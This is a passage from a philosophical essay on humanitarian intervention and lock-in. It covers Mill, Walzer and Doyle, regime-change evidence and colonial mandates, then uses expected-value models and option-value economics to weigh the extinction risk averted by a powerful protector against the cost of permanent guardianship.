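The international relations scholar Michael Doyle puts more weight on consequences. In *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009), he concludes that justified interventions go beyond Walzer's three cases, but that their defenders need more convincing criteria for when intervention will do more good than harm. In a Carnegie Council interview, *Michael Doyle on Nonintervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), he distinguishes two kinds of exception in Mill's argument. Outsiders may *disregard*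 the rule against intervention if the reason behind it is absent, as in a genocide, where a people is not working out its own future. They may *override* the rule if the reason still holds but something else matters more, such as a vital threat to their own security or enormous and seemingly unstoppable casualties.

By this distinction, a protector that seizes the weapon in the running example overrides the rule. The inhabitants still govern themselves, so the reasons for leaving them alone apply as strongly as before to everything unrelated to the weapon.

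Doyle also thinks that anyone who intervenes to stop a genocide has a duty to help rebuild the country. Walzer similarly argues in his 2006 preface that outsiders who overthrow a murderous government take on some responsibility for replacing it. These duties are humane, but they give a conscientious protector a reason to stay. Destroying an ingredient doesn't topple a government, so it creates much less of this duty.

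### Which parts of an intervention last

Mill's worry and the objection from lock-in can both be correct about a single rescue, even though they seem contradictory, because they concern different parts of it. Mill fears that whatever outsiders build will soon collapse, whereas the objection is that it will last forever.

Some effects of an intervention last without anyone maintaining them, such as the loss of an ingredient after the protector destroys its only supply. Others last because the people who maintain them benefit, as Bosnia's parties do from their vetoes. Free institutions are more fragile, because many people have to defend them and each gains little from doing so. An intervention's liberal parts may therefore disappear first, while its restrictive parts remain.

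Portugal may be a small example. In 1847, Britain helped impose a settlement in a Portuguese civil war. Mill praised it as a healing measure, since the rebel leaders soon became government ministers. But according to a 2020 blog summary of Doyle's article, he found that the intervention gave Britain lasting leverage over Portugal but did not secure peace.

A guardian that keeps propping up a parliament nobody would fight for may become permanent because the parliament would not last without it. In *When to Intervene*, Doyle calls an imposed government a "knapsack regime" if it collapses when the army that installed it leaves. The intervening power can prevent the collapse by staying, but Walzer warns that a prolonged intervention would itself become the greatest threat to the forces of freedom.

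### A partial test

Research on regime change can be used to check part of Mill's prediction. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied 70 twentieth-century cases in which one state forced out the leader of another, which remained formally sovereign. Because interveners may tend to pick countries where democracy is unlikely anyway, Downes and Monten compared these countries with similar ones that had not experienced such an intervention.

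On average, the target countries became little more democratic by comparison and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. In a policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten add that replacing only the leader worked worst. The Shah of Iran in 1953 and Augusto Pinochet in Chile in 1973 took power after American-backed coups and ruled as dictators.

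Some interveners also built democratic institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections. This helped only in countries that already had a developed economy, few social divisions and some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan met these conditions far better than Iraq did in 2003. Intervention could also restore an earlier democracy, as in France and Belgium in 1945, but such cases are little evidence of whether outsiders can create one.

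The result for institution-building is less settled than this summary suggests. In his review of the study, Mark Peceny (2014) notes that the full data set contains 107 regime changes since 1816. Efforts to build institutions had a clear positive link with democracy in a model that used all 6,618 cases, including those without an intervention. In the comparisons between similar countries, the link was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that chance alone would produce a link that strong up to one time in ten. Researchers usually require one in twenty or less.

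Peceny agrees that the comparisons between similar countries deserve more weight, but he worries about which interventions the study counts. It leaves out negotiated settlements such as Dayton and American efforts to reform allied governments, as in El Salvador, some of which may have promoted democracy. It also leaves out failed attempts to overthrow a government, such as the American-backed rebellion in Angola. A wider data set might give much the same answer, though he thinks nobody can be sure. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of foreign intervention, data that Doyle compiled with Camille Strauss-Kahn are consistent with the earlier findings.

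The evidence supports Mill's conclusion better than his explanation. Outsiders seldom create lasting free government, but Japan and West Germany became stable democracies without overthrowing their own rulers. Mill could answer that both had already learned something about parliamentary politics. Walzer notes that the Weimar Republic had ended only 12 years before the Allies began rebuilding German democracy. But economic development also seems to matter, and it has no role in Mill's argument.

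The study does not directly test lock-in or measure what an intervention prevented. A country that fails to become democratic may still change in many ways. For example, Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, finds that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. A rescue could also be worth it because it stopped a massacre, even if it failed to produce a democracy.

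### Who decides when a people is ready

Mill's rule against intervention protected only peoples he considered civilised. He wrote that "barbarians" had no rights as a nation, except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one as soon as possible. Until 1858 he had worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Tim Beaumont (2024), in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, finds the same exception in *On Liberty*, also from 1859. There Mill forbids society to coerce members of a civilised community for their own good, but does not rule out doing so to people outside one.

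This exception undermines Mill's main argument. He holds that a civilised people shows it is fit for freedom by taking it from its rulers, yet he would make a "barbarous" people wait until its rulers decide it is ready. Jennifer Pitts, cited in the notes to Doyle's 2009 article, objects that Mill placed nomadic tribes and bureaucratic empires in one category. Walzer argues that any line based on development would leave barbarians on both sides, so he drops the exception and applies the test of self-help to every people.

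A vastly superior guardian might be tempted to restore the exception, because every society would look undeveloped beside it. It could then postpone self-government indefinitely without lying. If it released its wards only when they could judge risks as well as it can, and its own judgement improved as fast as theirs, it would never release them. It could also mistake disagreement for immaturity, since people who want the guardian to leave will seem to underestimate the danger. The wards cannot use Mill's test either, because the guardian would defeat any uprising, and if they never rebel, they look content to remain under its care.

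After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under foreign administration because it held that their peoples could not yet "stand by themselves". In 1931 its Mandates Commission drew up conditions for independence, including a working administration and the ability to keep public order. Iraq became independent in 1932, and the following summer its army massacred Assyrian civilians. Some members of the commission had worried about the safety of Iraq's minorities, so a guardian's hesitation to give up control is not always a pretext.

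South West Africa, now Namibia, had the opposite experience. South Africa received the mandate in 1920 and refused to leave when the UN General Assembly ended it in 1966. Namibia became independent only in 1990.

In 1960, the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of political or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. This rule is meant to prevent endless delay, even though it means some countries will become independent before they are ready. The protector in the running example would have a stronger case for delay than the colonial powers had, because releasing its wards too early could destroy their civilisation. That danger would also give it a better excuse never to release them.

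### Authorship

Walzer's 1980 article offers a thought experiment about whether anything would still be missing if the guardian judged well, educated its wards and left. An imaginary Algeria has a brutal military and religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would gain the knowledge and will to run a free state, and they would feel no loss.

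The chemical would remove Mill's worry, because the new citizens would be attached to their institutions and able to maintain them. Walzer is still certain that Sweden should not use it. He argues that Algerian religion and politics have value for Algerians, which outsiders' preferences cannot override.

Some of this example's force probably comes from the fact that drugging people to change their beliefs would be wrong even if they had no shared history. Walzer also concedes that it may seem paradoxical to say that Algerians have a right to a state that violates their rights. An Algerian feminist might well ask which Algerians made this history. Walzer replies that foreigners cannot judge how much support her movement has until it wins at home. Jeff McMahan, a critic of Walzer's doctrine, argues that there are different ideals of self-determination, and that respecting self-determination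 does not require an almost exceptionless ban on intervention.

Imposing institutions on a people does not necessarily take away their authorship for good. In his 2006 preface, Walzer defends the American occupiers' decision to put equality of the sexes into Japan's constitution, partly because the Japanese can repeal it. They have to argue about the question among themselves, and they will get whatever arrangement a majority supports. The Algerians could also vote to restore their old regime after taking the chemical, but it would have removed the beliefs that might lead them to do so. A guardian that controlled every school for three generations might have much the same effect, whereas destroying an ingredient would not change anyone's beliefs.

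Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thinks that a superior being can diminish people's authorship without coercing or indoctrinating them. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live for centuries in comfort, while vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and cities and can do anything important better than a human. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds taking over as main character. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who is so powerful that the child heroes hardly need to be there.

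Yudkowsky objects to placing people with ordinary human emotions in competition with minds that far surpass them. He does not object to superior intelligence in itself, and thinks people could gradually grow into such minds. He suggests keeping the superior minds away from the activities in which people make their own destiny, or creating people who would not feel overshadowed. He also holds that when people need rescue, the rescuer should act as fast as possible and then stop.

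Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One argued that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from those who would seize power. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, someone will do so first and overshadow everyone else.

Yudkowsky's argument also relies on a preference that not everyone shares. Chess suggests that the effect of superior minds on human achievement depends on where they are active. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people still play in tournaments and care who wins, because the rules keep computers out. A protector that deals only with one weapon might leave most human achievement just as intact. A guardian that governs cannot be kept separate like this, because governing is one of the main ways a people shapes its history.

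### Extinction closes every path

However, an extinct civilisation can't invent, learn or make any more history, so extinction is at least as bad as any rescue in all three respects. The struggle Mill describes can likewise teach people only if they survive it.

This reply defeats the objection to a one-off intervention. When the protector destroys the weapon's ingredient, the inhabitants lose that substance and whatever they might have made with it. Without the experience of controlling the weapon themselves, they may also be careless with the next one, but letting them die would not teach them to be more careful. After the rescue, they can still argue about what happened and govern themselves.

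A standing restriction is harder to defend on the grounds that it prevents extinction. That argument supports a ban on building a weapon that could cause extinction, but a ban on research that might produce a shield against the weapon needs a separate defence, because the shield would also prevent extinction.

The reply needs still more support if it is to defend guardianship. Even if no smaller rescue would have worked, the danger does not justify control over matters unrelated to it, such as marriage law or how towns spend their taxes. A reason to take over government in the first year may also no longer hold in the hundredth. By then the reply depends on whether the guardian will ever let the inhabitants govern themselves and, if it will not, on how much a permanently guarded future is worth.

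## Weighing an ended future against a fixed one

A short calculation with made-up figures shows how the value of a permanently guarded future affects the case for rescue and which judgements the choice depends on.

### A rule for comparing the losses

Let extinction have a value of 0 and an open future a value of 1. The 1 is an average over everything that free people might do with their future, including their mistakes. Three other quantities matter:

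- p is the chance of extinction without intervention.
- q is the chance that the intervention causes lock-in.
- L is the value of the locked-in future, on the same scale.

Suppose that the intervention removes the danger of extinction entirely, and that a civilisation that survives without help keeps its open future. Then

value without intervention = 1 − p

value with intervention = (1 − q) + qL = 1 − q(1 − L)

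Intervention is better when the expected loss from lock-in, q(1 − L), is smaller than the expected loss from extinction, p. The table uses p = 0.2 and q = 0.3.

| Value of the locked-in future (L) | With intervention | Without intervention | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Intervene |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Stay out |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Stay out |

A negative L means the locked-in future is worse than extinction. The break-even value of L is 1 − p/q, which here is one third. The protector therefore only needs to know whether a guarded future is worth more than a third of an open one.

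If extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, the break-even value is 0 or lower, and any locked-in future that is better than extinction is good enough. Michael Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) gives an argument similar to Bostrom's that would put p close to 1. Huemer expects that as technology gets more powerful and cheaper to use, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and that somebody will. He doubts that defences would be enough, because destroying things takes fewer resources than protecting them. If he is right, even certain lock-in passes the test once L is slightly above 0. But his premise extrapolates a long way from present technology, and he ends by asking readers for a better solution than universal surveillance.

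Assuming that a rescue removes the danger entirely favours intervention. If a 5 per cent chance of extinction remains, the score for L = 0.5 falls from 0.85 to about 0.81, barely better than staying out. A rescue could also leave the survivors badly damaged. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a pedestrian killed by a bus. Following Jeff McMahan, he compares her death with the life she would have had without the accident, not with a few more weeks of life with terrible injuries. The rule likewise gives the rescued civilisation a full 1 if it escapes lock-in, but a protector that arrives after the first cities have burned may only be able to offer a future closer to the injured life.

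### Lock-in without a protector

A civilisation that survives without help might still fall under a permanent dictator of its own. Let r be the chance of this, and let q now be the chance of lock-in from any cause after a rescue. Intervention is then better when (q − r)(1 − L) is less than p, so only the additional risk of lock-in counts against it. If r is 0.1, the break-even L falls from one third to 0.

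This calculation keeps the total risk of lock-in after a rescue at 0.3. If the rescued civilisation faces the risk of a home-grown dictator as well, the case for rescue improves much less. An r of 0.1 means that one in eight unaided survivors loses its freedom (0.1 out of 0.8). If rescued civilisations that the protector has not locked in face the same one-in-eight risk, the break-even L falls only to about 0.30. The argument that they would have lost their freedom anyway therefore supports rescue mainly when the protector would prevent that loss.

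Estimates of r are guesses. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as that of extinction. Writing on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Part of his figure belongs in q rather than r, because he fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will be used to justify such a government. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower, on the grounds that most long-lasting regimes would still end.

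### Ord on unrecoverable dystopia

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form, "with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave the example of "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and enslaves people. If a guardianship fits this definition, L is close to 0 and the rule reduces to comparing p with q. But calling a guardianship a dystopia does not show that it has so little value.

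In a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces, Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if entering it destroyed almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future, even if it does not last for millions of years or is possible to escape. He calls it a "dark age" if it ends and leaves those chances intact.

So L depends on what follows the guardian as well as on life under it. Suppose a civilisation could expect a million good years but spends the first thousand under a guardian whose rule is worth nothing. If it then recovers fully, L is 0.999. If it has only a one in ten chance of recovering and otherwise dies out, L is about 0.1, even though life under the guardian is the same in both cases.

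### Between ruin and the best future

Many guardianships would be neither worthless nor ideal. MacAskill and Assadi are concerned with such futures, and they criticise *Maxipok*, Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe.

In the main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, but it would also reduce the value of civilisation at all future times by 5 per cent, through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity. In the rule's terms, p is 0.01, q is 1 and L is 0.95. The world government scores 0.95, and doing without it scores 0.99. Maxipok still recommends the world government, because a loss of 5 per cent is too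 small to count as an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi separate two effects of an action x, compared with a baseline b in which the actor's time or money goes to waste:

existential impact = (P_x − P_b) K_b

trajectory impact = P_x (K_x − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If b is the status quo, the world government's existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so its overall effect is −0.04. Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

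Ignoring trajectory impact would be reasonable if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or extremely good, whatever anyone does, a claim they call *Dichotomy*. L would then nearly always be close to 0 or 1. They discuss three possible grounds for Dichotomy.

A civilisation good enough to survive might gradually discover what is right and do it, but an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid any argument that might change his mind.

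The value of a future might also have an upper limit that most decent futures come close to. Few people would give up a guaranteed free and happy society of a hundred billion people for a small chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. But value would still have no lower limit, since adding more victims could always make a hell worse, so bad futures would still vary greatly in value.

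The best use of resources might be so much better than the others that everything else is nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They say that even if it is true, different groups may divide the resources, with some using them well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. This reply is weaker if a single guardian controls everything. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that people who are unsure which of these claims is true should expect a wide spread of outcomes.

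Dichotomy is probably too strong, but much of Maxipok would survive in practice if most lock-ins that move a civilisation away from the best futures destroyed more than nine-tenths of its value, and they might. The world-government example is no evidence against this weaker claim, because its 5 per cent loss is stipulated. Maxipok is also easier to coordinate around, since governments that disagree about the ideal society can still agree to avoid extinction. But neither point helps a protector choose between extinction and a guardianship that is worth half as much as freedom.

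### How moral views set L

On a *total view*, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. Extinction would therefore be an enormous loss. Huemer assumes a population of eight billion for a million years, with lives of 80 years, which gives 100 trillion future lives. A one in a million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. But by the same arithmetic, lock-in can also be an enormous loss. A 1 per cent risk of extinction means an expected loss of one trillion lives, while lock-in that permanently reduces the future's value by 5 per cent is as bad as losing five trillion.

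A total view can put L close to 0 even if nobody suffers. According to a dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, a classical utilitarian might regard it as a dystopia if everyone lived forever as comfortably as the most privileged people do today, because far more happiness might have been possible. A total view can also put L above 1. If a guardian would prevent poverty and disease better than free people would, a total view favours locking in its rule even if there is no weapon. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must think something besides welfare matters.

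Views centred on people now alive give a different result. They treat extinction as terrible mainly because it kills people, and give little or no weight to the generations who would never exist. If the guardian leaves the present inhabitants safe and prosperous, L might be 0.9, and intervention scores 0.97. If its rule turns harsh only after a century, L might not fall at all. These views therefore tend to favour rescue, but offer later generations little protection from the consequences of that rescue.

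One reason to hold such a view is unease about how far the claims of future people extend. A reviewer of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books objected that giving the whole future full weight threatens to make the living "moral slaves to that future". The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If he is right, L depends on what the inhabitants care about. People who mainly want their grandchildren to live might value a guarded future far more than people who have spent their lives building a republic.

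Views that prioritize preventing suffering may not fit the scale. On *negative utilitarianism*, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, and happiness cannot compensate. An open future that contains any suffering is then worse than an empty world, so it cannot be worth 1 if the empty world is worth 0. The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies that painlessly killing every human being would be good. Mogensen notes that this does not strictly follow, because animals would still suffer after humans were gone. Few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously.

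Someone can give extra weight to suffering and still prefer an open future to extinction. Suppose a guardian keeps 999 people in every thousand content and torments the other. If each contented life counts as 1 and each tormented life as −2,000, L is about −1. A guardian that reliably prevented torture could score higher than an open future, in which torture remains possible. A world run entirely by unconscious machines would be a catastrophe on most moral views but, as the EA Forum entry notes, perhaps not on one focused on suffering.

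On other views, self-government is valuable in itself, apart from any good decisions it produces. If it accounts for half the value of an open future, a guardian that provides everything else leaves L at 0.5, and intervention is still justified when p is 0.2 and q is 0.3. At those probabilities, self-government would have to account for more than two-thirds of the value to make intervention unjustified. Many people have valued their lives under rulers they did not choose, which is hard to reconcile with the view that life without political freedom is worth nothing.

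### Whether the two losses share a scale

The rule assumes that L is a number, but extinction and lock-in may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for this. If two options are equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better option. Suppose someone cannot rank a harsh guardianship against extinction, and the guardian then adds one public holiday a year. The guardianship has improved, but the person probably still cannot rank it against extinction, in which case the two were not equal to begin with.

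Mogensen describes another route to the same result. Under the *procreation asymmetry*, adding miserable people to the world makes it worse, but adding people whose lives are worth living does not make it better. He considers outcomes for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok:

- Afryea lives alone, with a welfare of 5.
- Afryea has 5 and Beom-seok has 1.
- Both have 4.

If Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5, adding Beom-seok at 1 does not make things worse, because his life is worth living. Giving both people 4 is better than giving them 5 and 1, because the total is higher and the shares are equal. So it cannot be worse than Afryea living alone with 5. But Afryea has then lost a unit of welfare. The only other change was adding Beom-seok, which was supposed to be neutral, yet his life seems to have cancelled out her loss.

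Mogensen shows that added lives can cancel out gains in the same way. He concludes that, contrary to some critics, the asymmetry does not make extinction desirable, but that it may also prevent survival from being better. A locked-in future full of contented people could then be neither better nor worse than extinction. The philosopher John Broome regards this cancelling of gains and losses as a reason to reject the view that such lives are neutral, while others accept it.

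Incommensurability does not always prevent a decision. Suppose L has no exact value, but every reasonable value lies between 0.4 and 0.7. All of these are above one third, so intervention is still the better choice. If the range runs from 0 to 0.6, it falls on both sides of one third, so the rule does not determine whether to intervene. The protector then has to rely on other reasons, such as what the inhabitants want.

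The rule also averages good and bad outcomes, which not everyone accepts as a way to choose between risks. If L is 0.25, the rule favors staying out, which scores 0.80, over intervening, which scores 0.775. A cautious chooser might still intervene, because the worst possible result would be 0.25 instead of 0.

### Self-determination as a constraint

If the loss of self-government is treated as a reduction in L, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A people's right to govern itself might instead be what Robert Nozick called a *side constraint* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint forbids violating a person's rights even to prevent more violations by other people. If so, the protector may not impose guardianship just because 0.85 is more than 0.80, or even because extinction would end self-government too.

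One reader of Huemer's post replied that when the long-term future is at stake, the consequences will dwarf any such constraint. That is true if one weighs the constraint against the consequences, but defenders of constraints deny that constraints work that way. Their difficulty is that an absolute constraint would require the protector to let a billion people die rather than govern them. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold in a catastrophe.

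Many philosophers accept a constraint that gives way when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the protector may impose guardianship only if this raises the expected score by at least 0.3. With p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and L = 0.5, the gain is 0.05, so the constraint holds. If p rises to 0.9, staying out scores 0.10 and the gain is 0.75, so the constraint gives way. Any particular threshold looks arbitrary, but this view explains why a slight advantage might not justify taking over a country while near-certain ruin would. It may also permit the protector to seize the weapon when the risk of ruin is much lower, since a people's right to govern itself does not obviously include letting its members destroy one another's cities.

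### Causing lock-in and allowing extinction

A protector that intervenes may cause lock-in, whereas one that stays out allows the inhabitants to cause their own extinction. Philippa Foot illustrated the difference between causing harm and allowing it with rescuers driving to save five people from drowning. They may pass by one other person who needs help, but they may not run over someone trapped on the road.

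If harm the protector causes counts twice as much as harm it allows, the verdict in the first row of the table changes. With L = 0.5, the expected loss from lock-in rises from 0.15 to 0.30, which is more than the 0.20 expected loss from extinction. The break-even L rises from one third to two-thirds.

The analogy is imperfect because most of the people who may end up under a permanent guardian are the same people who might otherwise have died. In this respect the protector resembles a surgeon who amputates a leg to save the patient, which is easier to justify than injuring a bystander to save someone else.

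But many of the patients would have recovered without surgery. If the two risks are independent, p = 0.2 and q = 0.3 give four possible cases:

- In 56 per cent, the civilisation would have survived anyway, and the protector does not lock it in.
- In 24 per cent, it would have survived anyway, and the protector locks it in.
- In 14 per cent, the protector prevents extinction without causing lock-in.
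- In 6 per cent, it prevents extinction but locks the civilisation in.

So when lock-in occurs, it is four times as likely to happen to a civilisation that never needed the rescue as to one that did. Afterwards, people may be unable to tell which kind they live in. Anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it therefore has a strong reason to demand a higher p before the protector acts.

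The distinction also faces the baseline problem, because a protector that stays out does more than fail to rescue strangers if the inhabitants relied on it for their defence.

### Consent and disagreement

The surgeon would normally ask the patient. If every inhabitant understood the risks and asked for guardianship, the self-determination constraint would lose much of its force, at least for them. In practice, they will disagree, and the protector cannot rescue only the people who agree. The majority's decision will therefore either put the minority under the protector's rule or leave them exposed to the weapon, along with children too young to have a view.

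Evidence may reduce disagreement about facts, such as how likely the weapon is to destroy everyone, but disagreement about what freedom is worth may be permanent. Suppose 60 per cent of the inhabitants set L at 0.6 and 40 per cent set it at −0.5. With the same p and q as before, a majority would vote for intervention. But the average L is 0.16, which is below the break-even value of one third, so a protector that averaged their views would stay out. Unlike voting, averaging takes into account how strongly the minority objects, but it rewards people who exaggerate and assumes that different people's figures are comparable.

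Later generations cannot vote. Ord suggests appointing officials to represent them, perhaps with seats in parliament, but acknowledges that nobody can ask future people how they would balance survival against quality of life. Their eventual approval would also be poor evidence if the guardian had educated them.

When there is no time to get consent, doctors may treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that almost anyone would agree. The same reasoning could justify taking away a weapon that hardly any inhabitant wants to exist. It is a poor justification for permanent guardianship, because many people would object to that if they could.

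### When nobody knows q or L

Scientists usually estimate the probability of a rare event by observing many trials. Ord points out that this is impossible for existential catastrophes, so people must rely on *evidential probabilities*, which express what the best available evidence suggests. He warns that institutions determined never to fail even once may "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential in another way, without anyone noticing. Estimates of q also lack trials, since no civilisation has ever had a protector that nobody could challenge.

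One response is to work with ranges. Suppose p is 0.2, q is between 0.1 and 0.6, and L is between −1 and 0.8. The expected loss from lock-in is then between 0.02 and 1.2, so we cannot use the rule to decide whether to intervene. But if p is 0.9 and the protector is confident that L is above 0, the expected loss from lock-in is less than 0.6 even with the highest q, and intervention is better across the whole range. Rough estimates can be enough when extinction is very likely and the worst forms of lock-in are not.

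If those forms cannot be excluded, even a small chance of one may outweigh a large chance of a better outcome. A 90 per cent chance that L is 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −5 give an average of −0.05. MacAskill and Assadi show how extreme this can become if there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, and a hell could in principle spread to all of them. On this view, a probability of such a hell only slightly above one in 10^22 would make human survival bad in expectation. They raise this as a problem for one defence of Maxipok and do not recommend extinction. A protector should hesitate to let a billion people die because of a probability too small for anyone to estimate.

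The estimates may also be biased. A protector that would gain power by intervening has a reason to overestimate p and underestimate q, perhaps without realising it. Caplan thinks the history of totalitarianism shows "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. This history is a reason to discount a protector's alarm, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because a civilisation that died out after underestimating the danger could not record its mistake. Better estimates would help with both errors, but the inhabitants may die before anyone can obtain them.

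## Option value when acting and waiting are both irreversible

Under the rule for comparing extinction with lock-in, the protector decides once, using the evidence it has that day. But it may be able to wait. A few years of watching might show that nobody is building the weapon, or that the weapon does not work. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for forests and pollution, and their best-known result is that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step. A rescue is a harder case because waiting can also lead to an irreversible loss.

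### Why future knowledge favours caution

The result goes back to two 1974 articles, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

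Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in its simplest form. Someone must decide in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in the second period, wild or developed, but everyone will know when that period begins. If the owner preserves the land for now, its expected value in the second period depends on whether the owner uses this information:

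with learning = the average of max(wild, developed)

without learning = max(average of wild, average of developed)

The difference between the two is the option value, which is never negative because an owner who sees the facts before choosing can do at least as well, on average, as one who chooses beforehand.

Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and wild land will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 8 on average, so an owner who goes by averages will plan to develop. An owner who waits will develop if the wild land turns out to be worth 0 and keep it if it is worth 16, for an average of 13. The option value is therefore 3. Developing today makes sense only if it earns more than 3 extra during the first period, whereas an owner who goes by averages would develop for any extra gain.

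Now suppose the wild land will be worth either 0 or 9. Developing is then the better choice either way, so the option value is zero. Waiting to learn is useful only if information will arrive and could change the decision. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can also make sense if the action will become more beneficial later. But it adds that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing the chance to act.

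Economists who study business investment reached the same result in a different way. A firm that can build a factory now, or wait until next year when it will know the price of its product, holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent.

The original result concerns all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but that it can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. Guardianship is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but a standing restriction can be stricter or looser, so the original result is a less certain guide to how strict it should be.

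In Arrow and Fisher's problem, the owner always has a reversible choice, since land left wild this year can still become a car park next year. The protector may have no such choice, because the civilisation may destroy itself if the protector stays out and may never govern itself again if the protector takes over.

### When the remedy is also irreversible

The remedy for an irreversible harm often has irreversible costs. The OECD gives the example of equipment, such as a fishing fleet, that its owners cannot readily convert to another use. Economists call money that nobody can get back a *sunk cost*. Pindyck (1999), in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, weighs these costs against the "sunk benefits" of preventing lasting damage. Because sunk costs are a reason to wait and sunk benefits are a reason to act, knowing that a decision is irreversible is not enough to determine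 when to make it.

Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) illustrates this with a small model. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. A policy that ends the emissions costs 2 billion dollars, all of it sunk. Society can adopt the policy now, or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton in the environment now does 20 dollars of damage a year. In ten years this will change to either 10 or 30 dollars, with equal probability, and then stay constant. The pollutant decays at 2 per cent a year, and Pindyck discounts future money at 4 per cent a year.

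At today's rate of damage, the emissions would cost society 2.5 billion dollars if they never stopped. The policy costs 2 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend adopting it now, for a gain of half a billion. To find out whether waiting would be better still, Pindyck compares two quantities:

opportunity cost of acting now = K(1 − ½e^(−rT))

opportunity benefit of acting now = D(1 − e^(−rT)) + ½D_low e^(−rT)

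K is the cost of the policy, r the discount rate and T the ten-year delay. D is the 2.5 billion dollars of damage, and D_low is the 1.25 billion dollars of damage the emissions would do at only 10 dollars a ton. The factor e^(−rT) is about 0.67, so a dollar in ten years is worth about 67 cents now.

The opportunity cost of acting now is the 1.330 billion dollars that society could expect to save by waiting. Acting now costs 2 billion dollars for certain. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.670 billion in today's money, because society would pay only if the damage turned out to be high, and would pay ten years later.

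The opportunity benefit is the pollution damage that acting now prevents. Emissions during the ten years of delay account for 0.824 billion dollars of it. The other 0.419 billion comes from later emissions in the case where the damage turns out to be low and a society that waited never adopts the policy. The total, 1.243 billion, is less than 1.330 billion, so society should wait even though adopting the policy now would pay for itself.

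Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Opportunity cost of acting now | Opportunity benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Society can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
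| Future damage is 0 or 40 dollars a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

With slower decay, each ton does harm for longer, so delay does more damage. If society can recover most of the policy's cost, it risks much less by acting early, because it can cancel the policy in ten years if the damage turns out to be low. Cancelling would also reduce the benefit, since society would go back to polluting, but by less than it reduces the cost. Under the original assumptions, cancelling is worthwhile only if society can recover at least 62.5 per cent of what it spent.

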